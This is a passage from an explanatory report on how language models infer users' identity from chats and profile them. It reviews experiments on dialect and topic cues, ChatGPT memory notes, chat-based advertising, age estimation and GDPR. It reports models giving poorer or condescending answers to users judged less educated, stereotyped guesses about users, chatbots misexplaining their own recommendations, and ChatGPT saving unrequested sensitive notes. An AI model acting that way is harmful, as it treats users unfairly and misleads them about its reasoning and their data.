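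This design is also only partly paired. The final question stays the same, but the conversations before it differ in everything the participants chose to write about. The groups also differ in other ways. For example, most of the Black participants came from Africa, so their results may not generalize well to African Americans. The experiment is less controlled but closer to ordinary use, where an assistant has a history of chats that nobody has prepared to contain just one clue.

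### Stated and implied traits compared

Several studies compare the effect of traits given in a profile with that of traits shown in conversation. In *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors*, Zhong, Li and colleagues gave models either a profile of the user or an artificial dialogue that showed the same traits, then asked questions from a survey of cultural values. Most models expressed different values for users of different ages and levels of education. Consistency between the two methods varied, and was higher in models with stronger reasoning abilities. Users may not want an assistant's apparent values to change with their age.

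*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* covers seven models and more than ten million responses. When the user's message stated an age, gender or ethnicity, answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons. With real conversation histories, answers differed significantly in nine.

Stating a trait can reverse its effect on the answers. Models recommended salaries up to 5,000 dollars higher to older users who stated their age, and advised them to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often. In Kearney and colleagues' experiment with real conversations, older users got lower salary suggestions and less encouragement to see a doctor. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is not exact. The reversal may occur because models treat a stated age as a request to take it into account. A 60-year-old who mentions their age alongside a list of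 symptoms may well want that, but someone whose age only shows in their writing hasn't asked for it.

Tonneau and colleagues examined the consistency of different cues most closely, using 14.8 million prompts and three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For each question, they measured how a cue changed the answer compared with no cue, then checked whether two cues changed the same answers in the same way. A correlation of 1 would mean the patterns matched perfectly.

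| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same type of cue, Black and white users | 0.98 |
| Names taken from different lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Name and stated race, same race | 0.84 |
| Dialect and any other cue, Black users | 0.49 |

The type of cue mattered more than the race it was meant to signal. Names typical of Black and white users had almost the same effect on the answers, while a name and a dialect that both signalled a Black user had quite different effects. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured white users. If the direction most cues showed is taken as correct, an auditor who tried only one type of cue would have got the direction of the racial difference wrong about a third of the time.

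GPT-5.2's legal advice was also more favourable to Black users with some cues and less favourable with others. It is the newest commercial model in any of these studies, but newer ones have since replaced it. The researchers used it through OpenAI's developer interface and limited it to one-word or numerical answers, so its results may not match what people see in ChatGPT. We can't tell from GPT-5.2's one-word advice or from the newer open models whether the large accuracy gaps of 2024 have since shrunk or grown.

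### Why the answer changed

A paired test can show that changing the prompt changed the answer, but even a small change alters several things at once. Alexei's biography combines a nationality, a lack of schooling, a village, several hobbies and broken English. Rewriting a question in dialect changes its vocabulary, grammar and formality as well as what it suggests about the writer.

Claude's poor answers to less educated foreign users could have several explanations. The model might have estimated that these users would not understand a better answer. It might have continued in the style of the user's biography, as language models often do with earlier text, which would explain the replies in mock dialect. Or its safety training might have made it cautious when a question about bombs followed a mention of Russia. All three would produce much the same scores, but only the first clearly involves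 evaluating the user, which the GDPR's definition of profiling requires.

Claude sometimes gave a reason, as when it told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". That reads like a judgment about the user's education, and the user would have good grounds to complain. But the stated reason is also generated text and may not explain the response accurately. When Kantharuban and colleagues questioned chatbots about race, the chatbots often explained their own recommendations incorrectly. To find out whether a model had inferred something about the user, researchers need to separate the effect of the trait from the effects of the topic and style that come with it, or examine the model's internal workings.

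## Whether models infer identity or react to topic and style

An assistant might suggest a lower salary to a 25-year-old than to a 55-year-old for either of two reasons. It might have estimated each user's age from the conversation and adjusted the figure. Or the younger user might have just been discussing job hunting, a topic that might lower the figure for anyone who brings it up. The younger user loses the same amount of money either way, but only the age estimate is a conclusion about the person, and evaluating someone seems to require such a conclusion. Whether reacting to the topic could itself be profiling of the user's interests is a separate legal question.

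The cause also determines what would fix the problem. If the model estimates age, the company can try to prevent the estimate or its use, but this achieves nothing if the model is reacting to the topic of job hunting. In an experiment in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, researchers told models not to base their advice on any characteristic of the user, but this helped only with political questions.

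### A causal model of the answer

Jin and colleagues represent the problem as a causal diagram. The prompt conveys a meaning, such as a question about the colour of a football, and may also lead the model to infer a background, such as "American". Both can influence the answer. Implicit personalization occurs if the inferred background, *B*, has a causal effect on the answer, *Y*.

In the notation of causal inference, do(*B* = American) means setting the background to "American" from outside while leaving everything else alone. The background affects the answer if

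*P*(*Y* | do(*B* = American)) ≠ *P*(*Y* | do(*B* = British)),

where *P* gives the probability of every possible answer. The definition compares whole sets of probabilities because answers are texts, which one cannot simply subtract from each other.

Nobody knows where a large model stores *B*, if it stores it at all, so researchers cannot set it directly. Jin and colleagues instead use what they call indirect intervention. They change the prompt so that it points to a different background but keeps its meaning, and treat this as a substitute for changing *B*. Their test of whether students get worse essays when they write in African American English works as follows:

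1. Take an essay question from a standard English exam. One asks whether people are never satisfied with what they have.
2. Have GPT-4 rewrite it in African American English. The new version begins "Y'all think people ain't never content with what they got".
3. Have the model under test write an essay in response to each version.
4. Grade both essays with an automated scorer and subtract one grade from the other.
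5. Repeat this for all 518 exam questions and average the differences.

The average gap could differ from zero by chance. If the style of the question made no difference, each gap between grades would be as likely to favour one style as the other. To test this, the researchers randomly flip the signs of the gaps many times and count how often the new average is at least as far from zero as the real one. With only four gaps of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1, two of the sixteen possible sign patterns give an average that far from zero, a probability of 12.5 percent. That would be weak evidence, but with 518 questions the test can detect much smaller effects.

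Jin and colleagues tested seven models with standard, African American and second-language English. The average gap between standard and African American English was 0.25 points for GPT-4 and 0.79 for Alpaca, an early open model. They report a disparity only for Alpaca, but by their stated significance threshold, six of the seven models' scores differed between at least two of the three styles.

The rewriting did not always preserve the meaning. The original exam question includes an instruction to use specific reasons, but the version in African American English has only "Why you say that?" A model might write a vaguer essay because that instruction is missing.

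A more basic problem is that the diagram has no arrow from the wording straight to the answer, so it allows style to affect the answer only through an inferred background. But a model that only matches the prompt's style, answering a casual question casually, would test positive for implicit personalization without inferring anything. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the test can also miss an inference, because a model might identify a user's background and not use it.

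Another of their experiments has the same ambiguity. In each prompt, the user said they held a true or false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and then asked about something else, such as whether vaccines cause autism. GPT-4's accuracy was about seven points lower when the belief was false. The model might have inferred that the user was someone who wants to hear such claims, or one false statement in the context might have made another more likely.

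### Stereotypes in synthetic conversations

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) provides the best evidence that models infer identity. It tests three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on 14,000 conversations built from templates. In each conversation, the user says hello and then makes six requests for advice about a food, drink, hobby or character trait. Some conversations are neutral, with items like bread or watching movies, while in the others all six items match a stereotype of one group, such as miso soup for Asian people or beer for men.

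At several points, the researchers inserted the sentence "I think the race of this user is", or the equivalent for age, gender or social class, and measured the surprisal of each group's name as the continuation. Surprisal is higher the less likely the model considers a word. They also applied a linear probe to the activations, which they had trained only on introductions in which users either stated their group or gave no information about it. If the probe outputs "Asian" after a conversation about miso soup, the activations resemble those of a model whose user has said they are Asian.

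After stereotypically Asian conversations, the probe classified the user as Asian 98.8 percent of the time for Gemma, compared with 7.4 percent after neutral ones. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 percent. Yet when the simulated user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 percent of the time. The assumption was more visible in answers to indirect questions. For example, when asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

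In other conversations, the user stated an identity at the start and then mentioned things stereotypical of a different group. Stating an identity usually weakened the effect of the stereotypes but did not always override it. With Gemma, the probe reported the stereotyped group more often than the stated one when users had introduced themselves as white or non-binary. Llama mostly retained the stated race but still assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. The share of Gemma's answers that mentioned the stereotyped gender also rose, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points depending on the genders involved.

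Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by steering. While the model ran, they scaled the probe's weights for the user's stated group and added them to the activations at several layers. The stated group then had the lowest surprisal in more than 77 percent of conversations, and for many groups in all conversations. When the user had stated nothing, the researchers steered towards "no information". This generally failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

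The successful steering shows that these numbers can change what the model writes, but not that the model normally relies on them. When the steering factor was large enough, the answer was only the group's name, so steering may partly work by forcing that name into the text. Ablation is a more direct test of whether the model uses the information.

The set-up also makes inference unusually easy. Few people mention six stereotypes of their own group in a row, and the inserted sentence encourages guessing. The festival story needs a cultural setting, and the model has to base that choice on something. The probe is also not fully reliable, since it tended to classify users of Gemma and Llama as children even after neutral conversations. Still, the experiment shows that a model can turn a topic into an assumption about the user, and that this can override what the user has said.

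### Guesses from neutral questions

Models will also guess a writer's identity from almost no evidence. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 ordinary questions, such as how to apply for a business loan or what to know before a cruise. They asked each model to infer the writer's gender, race, social class and education, and whether the writer lived in a city or the countryside. The researchers had removed questions that contained clues to the writer's identity, so the right response was to decline.

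GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models guessed male much more often than female, and nearly all guesses about race were "white". The models also typically guessed that the writer was well off, well educated and urban. Telling the models to abstain when they lacked evidence eliminated nearly all guesses about gender and race, but some guesses about education remained.

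The results show that models will guess when researchers ask them to, but not that they do so when someone just asks about business loans. To test whether such guesses affect ordinary answers, Panda and colleagues had three models answer each question without any information about the user, then again for a man and for a woman. The first answer was slightly closer to the one for the gender the model had guessed. For example, when GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed male, the average distance was 0.93 from the answer for a man and 0.96 from the answer for a woman.

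This might mean that the plain answer was already tailored to a man. But when a woman states her gender in a question about software, the model might add remarks about women in the industry. Those remarks would make her answer differ more from the plain one even if the model had assumed nothing about the original user. The gaps were also tiny, at 0.01 to 0.03 in every comparison.

Writing style can suggest a group as well. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found that language models associate Straattaal, a variety of Dutch street language, with people from a migration background, and standard Dutch with people without one. The larger commercial models generally had stronger associations. A model with these associations could infer that a user who writes in Straattaal has a migration background, but the associations alone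 don't show that it does.

### The same test on real conversations

A year after their experiment with stereotypes, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández studied the question again with Gabriele Sarti and reached a very different conclusion. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* replaces the templates with two collections of real conversations whose participants had reported their own traits. One is PRISM, which Kearney and colleagues had used to show that answers vary with the user's background. The other is the Community Alignment Dataset, with 26,521 English conversations by people in India and the United States.

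Kimi K2.6 was asked to infer PRISM users' traits from single conversations. The scores below are roughly the percentage of guesses that were correct.

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always naming the most common group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

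Kimi beat the simple rule in only two of the seven categories, and it too named the most common groups more often than it should have. Linear probes on two smaller models did better than chance, but poorly. Their best score was about 70 on choices between two equally common groups, where guessing would give 50. So the activations contained some information about the user, but much less than they did in the synthetic conversations.

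In a separate experiment, the researchers added questions about salaries, health, law, benefits and politics to the end of each conversation. Where salary suggestions differed significantly between groups, the largest gap averaged about $360. Suggestions differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

These two figures exaggerate the contrast, because averages over many people always vary less than the most extreme individuals. A fairer comparison takes pairs of users and measures how far apart their suggested salaries are. For Gemma, the average differences were:

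| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Belonging to different groups added at most 14 dollars to the difference between two users, while discussing different topics added more than 170. Most of the difference remained even when both users belonged to the same group and discussed the same topic. PRISM sorts conversations into only 22 broad topics, so much of the remainder may come from finer details of the subject or from how people wrote.

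The Community Alignment Dataset identifies topics more precisely, by the exact question that opened the conversation. In that dataset, a statistical model that included topic, writing style, emotion and the user's traits accounted for 77.5 percent of the variation in Llama's salary suggestions, and topics were the strongest predictors. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher suggested salaries, and those about tight budgets or job hunting led to lower ones.

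Some effects have no obvious explanation. People who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. A conversation about abortion made Gemma's legal advice more favourable to the user and Qwen's less favourable.

### How a topic can stand in for a group

A model that reacts only to topics can still disadvantage a group whose members tend to discuss different things. Suppose that mentioning job hunting lowers any user's suggested salary by 1,000 dollars, and that 40 percent of younger users mention it but only 10 percent of older users do. The average falls by 400 dollars for the younger group and 100 dollars for the older one, which creates a 300-dollar gap even though the model has not estimated anyone's age.

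*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* found several such patterns in PRISM. Younger participants talked more about job hunting and got slightly lower salary suggestions. Women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, which tends to make later political answers more liberal, and the political answers they received were more liberal.

Topic explains only part of the differences between groups. When the researchers took topic into account, the influence of users' demographic traits on the answers typically fell by about 14 percent. The rest could come from style, from differences within a topic, or from some inference about the user.

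The argument from topics is also incomplete because the study compares answers with users' actual traits, while a model can act on a false assumption about the user. In the Community Alignment Dataset, most participants got their opening question at random from a fixed list, so a conversation about luxury travel is weak evidence of the person's income. The model had no information about this random assignment, so it might still have suggested a higher salary because it inferred that the user was wealthy. The statistics would show an effect of topic, even though the model had estimated the user's economic situation.

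### The model's guess and the intended cue

Tonneau and colleagues come closest to testing for such false assumptions. Besides asking each model for advice, they used the same prompts to ask whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 8B almost always recognised users whom a note described as Black, but both models did much worse with indirect cues. Llama identified 14.5 percent of users as Black from dialect, and GPT-5.2 identified 9.7 percent. When an earlier conversation was the only cue, all three models stayed below 2 percent.

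The researchers then checked whether the advice followed the race the cue was meant to signal or the race the model guessed. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the model's guess significantly predicted the advice and had a larger effect than the intended race. For instance, GPT-5.2 suggested salaries about $1,240 higher when it guessed that the user was Black rather than white. Its guess made no significant difference on health and legal questions.

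That is some evidence that the model infers an identity and that the inference influences its answer, even when the inference is wrong. It is not conclusive, because the model made the guess in a separate exchange. The same words could have caused both the guess and the higher salary without the guess affecting the salary.

OLMo 2 provides the clearest evidence for the opposite view. Of the three models, its advice changed most when a question was in African American English, yet it never classified the writer of such a question as Black. Dialect can therefore change the advice of a model that shows no sign of identifying the user's race, plausibly because dialect also changes the text's complexity. A standard measure of reading difficulty, based on word and sentence length, predicted the advice in all nine combinations.

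The comparison of cues in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* is also evidence against models inferring a stable identity. If a model recognised from earlier messages that a user was a woman and used this in its answers, those messages should affect the answers in much the same way as the statement "I am a woman". But of the nine comparisons where real message histories led to significant differences between groups, only two showed the same differences with any other cue.

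In some tasks, the effect of race reversed depending on whether models saw a user's history or were told the user's race. When models judged who was at fault in personal disputes, histories from white users tended to lower their accuracy and histories from Black users tended to raise it, but stating the user's race had the opposite effect. The study used only five histories for each group and did not control their topics, so a few unusual ones could have influenced the result. As with a stated age, models may also have treated a stated race as a request to consider it. Even so, these results are hard to explain if the model reduces every cue to the same label for the user.

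### Why the two sides disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how many clues the models had. Neplenbroek and colleagues' synthetic users mentioned only stereotypes, while many PRISM participants discussed abortion or immigration because the researchers had asked for a controversial subject. One such conversation may not reveal the user's age or marital status, even to a human reader.

Models can infer a great deal when they have better clues. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer eight traits, including age, income and location. Its first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 recognises the term as a traffic manoeuvre typical of Melbourne. Removing place names with a commercial anonymisation tool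 lowered its accuracy on location from about 86 to 55 percent, which is still high for text without explicit locations.

But the 85.5 percent applies only to a selected group of Reddit users. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and included only cases where human readers were at least quite certain of their judgments about a user's traits. They had no independent record of those traits, so they counted a guess as right if it matched the readers' judgment. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 can find clues that a careful person would find, much faster and more cheaply. Kimi, by contrast, had to infer the traits of people whose conversations often contained no such clues.

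The length of the history matters too. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After removing messages in which users directly stated traits such as their age or gender, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer each person's age group, gender and country. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.76 for gender, compared with 0.52 for always naming the most common gender. It scored 0.51 for age group and 0.86 for country, where the use of Portuguese identified many of the Brazilians.

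For at least half of the users whose gender or country the model got right, it needed only the first 5 percent of the history. Length may still matter, however. Participants averaged roughly a thousand messages each, so 5 percent would be about fifty, far more than a typical research conversation contains.

The model wrongly classified half of the women as men, and its stated reason was often that they had asked about programming or finance. It also misidentified many fluent English speakers in Nigeria and Pakistan as American or British, and placed no user over 45 in the right age group. A model can react to a topic by inferring something about the person, so evidence that topic matters doesn't rule out inference.

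Finally, being able to infer a trait is different from using it. Staab, Zaman and Garimella, and Panda and their colleagues all told the model to guess, and usually to explain its reasoning. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) also set the model an explicit task, which was to work out the real identities of pseudonymous Hacker News users. Working as an agent with internet access, it did so with high precision and matched what would take a human investigator hours. These results show what a company could learn about its users if it set a model to the task, but they don't show that a model does any of this when it answers an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe.

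The user who asks about compound interest in dialect has sent the assistant one short message and has not asked it to guess anything. OLMo's results show that the wording alone could change the answer, so a simpler explanation of compound interest would be weak evidence that the model had formed a view of the user's education. The evidence of inference is much stronger if the service has months of conversations and instructs a model to summarise what they reveal about the user.

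## User profiles that are written down: memory, advertising and age estimates

Several chat products use a model to infer what their users are like. ChatGPT's memory condenses months of conversations into a description of the user, its advertising system can draw on that description, and an age estimator sorts accounts into adults and minors. OpenAI built these user models deliberately, so no probe is needed to show that they exist. It is less clear how much they contain and how often they are wrong.

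### From a remark to a later answer

In ChatGPT's original memory design, a note went through four steps:

1. The user mentioned something, for example that they were training for a marathon. Either the user asked ChatGPT to remember it, or the model judged that it could be useful later.
2. The model sent a sentence about it to a tool called "bio", which stored the sentence and returned a short confirmation. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, used these confirmations to find the notes in users' exported data.
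3. When the user started another conversation, the software added stored notes to the context.
4. The model read the notes together with the new question, so a request for weekend plans might now produce a long run.

These notes went out of date unless the user edited them. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's example of a memory that contained both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

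The system OpenAI released in June 2026 updates its memories automatically, using the background process that has gone through past chats since 2025. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, recall of facts in OpenAI's internal tests rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent, and answers followed users' preferences 71.3 percent of the time, up from 55.3 percent. Paying users in the United States got the system first, and free users were due to follow within weeks, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*.

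The change also affects whether memory legally counts as profiling. A note that someone is training for a marathon may only repeat what they said. A process that reads many chats has to determine what is still true of the user and what matters about them, which is closer to assessing a person. OpenAI designed the process to do this, so it could hardly argue that the assessment was an accidental result of predicting the next word.

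### What users can see and delete

ChatGPT's new memory system writes a summary that users can open and edit. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a page with categories such as work, hobbies, travel and education, where users can choose "Make a correction" or "Don't mention this again" for individual entries. Judging by its label, the second option stops ChatGPT from bringing up an entry but may not delete it.

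The summary is a high-level synthesis and may leave out details that are less relevant or not appropriate to show there, according to a member of OpenAI's user forum who relays the company's explanation in the thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* An omitted detail about the user is still personal data, so a formal access request under Article 15 of the GDPR should cover it.

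Deleting a memory takes some work. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explained that, in the original design, deleting a chat did not delete the notes saved from it. OpenAI now tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to remove the information from any archived chats, files and connected apps that also contain it. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Someone who wants ChatGPT to forget a divorce may have mentioned it in a dozen conversations about flats, holidays and sleep, and would have to find them all. Using a temporary chat from the start is easier, because temporary chats neither use nor update the memory.

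### The notes of 80 users

Dash and colleagues examined what ChatGPT had saved about people. They studied 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested copies of their data under Article 15 and donated them for research. The files contained 2,050 notes about 65 participants. All the notes came from the bio tool, so the results describe the notes that ChatGPT wrote during conversations and not its newer background summaries.

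Users had asked for very few of the notes. The researchers searched the message before each note for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases, or 4 percent. They concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96 percent unprompted. A keyword search can miss requests that are phrased differently, perhaps especially in other languages, and 60 percent of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But it would have to miss many hundreds of requests to reverse the conclusion that ChatGPT created most of the notes unprompted. OpenAI describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, although it says elsewhere in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful information without a request.

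Dash and colleagues classed 52 percent of the notes as psychological. In one example, the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". Some notes were less intimate, because the category covers desires, which the researchers define to include preferences and goals. A note that someone wants to learn Spanish might count. This breadth hardly matters under the GDPR, because its definition of profiling explicitly mentions personal preferences and interests.

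The researchers found that 84 percent of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT. The remaining 16 percent, more than 300 notes, presumably include conclusions that went beyond the user's words, which a user would most want to check.

### Why 28 percent is too low

The study also reports that 28 percent of the notes contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, but the legal definition covers far more of them than that. The researchers gave GPT-4o the definition and had it label each note. The types of data they report, such as names and details of economic or social identity, closely follow the examples in Article 4(1). Those examples explain how someone can be identified, and any information relating to an identifiable person counts as personal data.

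A note in a logged-in account relates to an identifiable person even if it doesn't contain a name. "Likes Thai food" is therefore personal data as much as "is called Maria", and so are nearly all of the 2,050 notes. The participants obtained the notes by using a right that covers only personal data. The 28 percent is better understood as a rough estimate of the share of notes with details that could help identify someone if the notes were separated from the account.

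GPT-4o's labels are not very reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 100 notes and agreed with each other 88 percent of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74 percent of the time on average. These figures cover personal data and special category data together. If GPT-4o's rates of 28 and 7 percent were correct, someone who marked no notes as containing either kind of data would agree with the correct labels more than 80 percent of the time.

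The 7 percent figure for special category data still matters. Health was the most common type, and 54 percent of participants had at least one such note. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save this information unless the user explicitly asks. Seven percent of 2,050 notes is a little over 140, so even if all 84 explicit requests had been about sensitive matters, about 60 sensitive notes would be unrequested. GPT-4o may have labelled some of these wrongly, but it may also have missed notes that imply an illness or a religion without stating it, which Article 9 can also cover.

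### Conversations as advertising signals

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It then added eight other countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries*. On 24 August it launched the ads in 31 European countries. Only users on the Free and cheap Go plans see ads, and Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages and features.

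OpenAI selects advertisements by their expected relevance and outcomes. If personalization is on, the system can use past chats and memories as well as the current conversation. It can also use answers that ChatGPT has already personalized, so a memory can influence the choice of advertisement either directly or through the wording of an answer. Advertisers receive only aggregate figures, such as the number of clicks.

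European users get ads without personalization for now. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT ads hit Europe on Monday, but not the personalized kind* notes that they therefore have nothing to consent to yet. However, OpenAI seems to be preparing for personalized ads. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reports that in June the company updated its European advertising policy to rely on explicit consent instead of legitimate interests.

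Advertisements that depend only on the current conversation resemble contextual advertising in newspapers, where a car maker buys space next to a car review. But every reader sees the same newspaper page, while a conversation with an assistant is often about the person having it. OpenAI tells marketers in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that people explain "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". If someone asks for a mattress and mentions a bad back, a small flat and a recent redundancy, choosing an advertisement by the word "mattress" involves little inference about them. Choosing one for cheap credit because they have lost their job would involve estimating their economic situation, even if the system used only the current chat. Advertising may therefore still involve profiling when personalization is turned off.

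OpenAI keeps advertisements out of conversations on sensitive topics, including personal health and politics. This protects users from some of the most unwelcome targeting, but the system first has to identify which conversations are about someone's health.

Meta uses people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalize the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. In October 2025 it announced that this would begin on 16 December, though not initially in the EU or the United Kingdom. A user who asks the assistant about hiking might then see advertisements for boots in another app. In 2024 Google began placing advertisements in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. These advertisements are closer to ordinary search advertising because they respond to a particular query.

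Chat services can also pass information to outside companies without showing advertisements. KREMER LEGAL's *Wer liest bei KI-Chatbots mit?* (2026) summarises tests of nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, by the IMDEA Networks Institute. Three of the nine websites passed automatically generated summaries of chats to third parties. Five gave third parties full access to conversations through links, if the links were public. An outside company could add a chat summary to a profile that the user cannot see or correct in the chatbot's settings.

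### The Snapchat ruling and the warning from Lower Saxony

When ChatGPT was about to start showing advertisements in Europe, Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) noted that it was unclear how regulators would approach them. A German court soon partly answered this question in a case about Snapchat, a photo and messaging app for users aged 13 and over. Before people first used its chatbot, My AI, they had to tap "Okay" on a notice that was shown only once. It said that the chatbot could use what they told it to personalize their experience, including advertisements (Pfitzer, *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*, 2026). The federation of German consumer organisations sued, arguing that the chatbot encouraged people to share personal information.

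On 17 September 2026 the Cologne Regional Court ruled for the federation. It held that a company needs explicit consent to process sensitive data that users tell a chatbot, even if they volunteer it, as Föhlisch explains in *LG Köln*. Pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. So Snap, the company behind Snapchat, could not use what a teenager confided to the chatbot for advertising just because the teenager had chosen to share it.

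Lawyers and campaigners describe the ruling's scope differently. Föhlisch's account concerns sensitive data, while Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026) refers to personal information in general. The difference may matter little in practice, because a chatbot company cannot easily separate remarks about heartbreak or illness from the rest of a conversation. The ruling comes from a regional court and does not bind other courts in Germany or elsewhere.

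On 1 October 2026, two weeks after the judgment, the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony publicly warned of the data protection risks of personalized advertising in AI chatbots (LfD Niedersachsen, 2026). The warning was not a finding that anyone had broken the law, and OpenAI was not yet offering personalized advertisements in ChatGPT in Germany.

### What a log reveals without a name

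Companies that share chat logs with researchers, or keep them under a court order, usually remove names first. Zaman and Garimella studied how much the remaining text reveals. Before removing anything, they found personal information in 34.5 percent of 1.24 million messages, and half of the users had disclosed some within the first 14 percent of their history. Without the users' explicit statements about themselves, Llama 3.3 70B could still infer country and gender fairly well, but it did much worse on age.

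The model's errors followed a pattern. The researchers read 600 of its explanations and identified four stereotypes behind its guesses. It associated technical topics with men, technical skill with the West, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with youth. It placed roughly a quarter of the Nigerian users and half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country. A woman in Lahore who writes software and is fluent in English could easily be profiled as an American man. Users who fit the stereotypes lose privacy because the model guesses correctly, and the others get advertisements, or perhaps answers, meant for somebody else.

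For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had records of Google searches and YouTube use. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while ChatGPT conversations revealed more about age, education and voting preference. The group was small and unbalanced, with 174 men and only 18 people aged 45 or over, so the comparison is tentative. If it holds, a company with a search engine and a chatbot could learn more about its users by combining data from both than from either alone.

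Zaman and Garimella conclude that removing explicit identifiers does not make a chat archive non-personal. Their results support this only indirectly, because the GDPR stops applying when nobody can reasonably identify the person, and knowing that someone is a young man from Nigeria does not single him out among millions. The experiment in which an AI agent worked out the real names of pseudonymous Hacker News users is better evidence that people can be identified without explicit identifiers. But if a chat company infers traits from its own logs, where each history belongs to an account, the guesses are personal data from the start because the account already identifies the user.

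Some systems score users as their main function. ProfiLLM, a research framework from 2025, has a language model estimate how much a chatbot user knows about computing and security from what they write, and revise the scores as the conversation continues. A help desk could use it to give beginners simpler instructions. The result might look much like a simple reply to a misspelled question about compound interest, but here the system has clearly estimated the user's ability. Even on the narrow reading of "evaluate", a company that uses such a tool on identifiable customers is profiling them.

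### Estimating a user's age

ChatGPT's age estimator is also designed to draw a conclusion about each user. Besides the times of use and general topics mentioned earlier, it uses the user's stated age and how their use changes over time. The result affects advertising as well as sensitive content, since OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it believes belong to minors.

The two possible errors have quite different consequences. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult loses the extra restrictions and may see advertisements. An adult mistaken for a minor gets more restricted answers and has to give the company more revealing data, such as a selfie, to correct the error.

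Even a fairly accurate estimator would make this second mistake often. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and that the system recognises 90 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It would then flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so one in three flagged users would be an adult. A company can reduce that share by requiring stronger evidence before it flags an account, but it will then miss more minors. Zaman and Garimella found a stereotype that links contemporary interests with youth, so adults with those interests might be most at risk of being flagged if an estimator relied heavily on topics. However, their model had only the text, while OpenAI's has other signals.

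OpenAI and other companies can reply that they have to estimate age to protect children. Children can easily enter a false date of birth, so a service that relies on self-reported age will give many of them the adult version. The alternatives are not obviously better for privacy. A company could demand identity documents from everyone, or give every adult the restricted version meant for a 14-year-old.

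That is a good argument for allowing age estimates, but they may still be profiling. It also overstates what the law requires. Under Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, which restricts advertising to minors, platforms do not have to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. Recital 38 of the GDPR calls for special protection when companies use children's data for marketing or to create user profiles, and an age estimator has to analyse children's behaviour as well as adults'. The case for estimation is therefore much stronger if the company uses the result only to protect minors and does not keep the underlying analysis for other purposes.

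### Which inferences users accept

People may mind a system drawing conclusions about them less than the law's concern with profiling suggests. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history and shows what a model could infer from it. The tool first extracts facts from the messages, then uses them to guess things the person didn't say. In the paper's example, a user asks for help with an email requesting sick leave and mentions that she can still send a client some work that evening. The tool infers, with 78 percent confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

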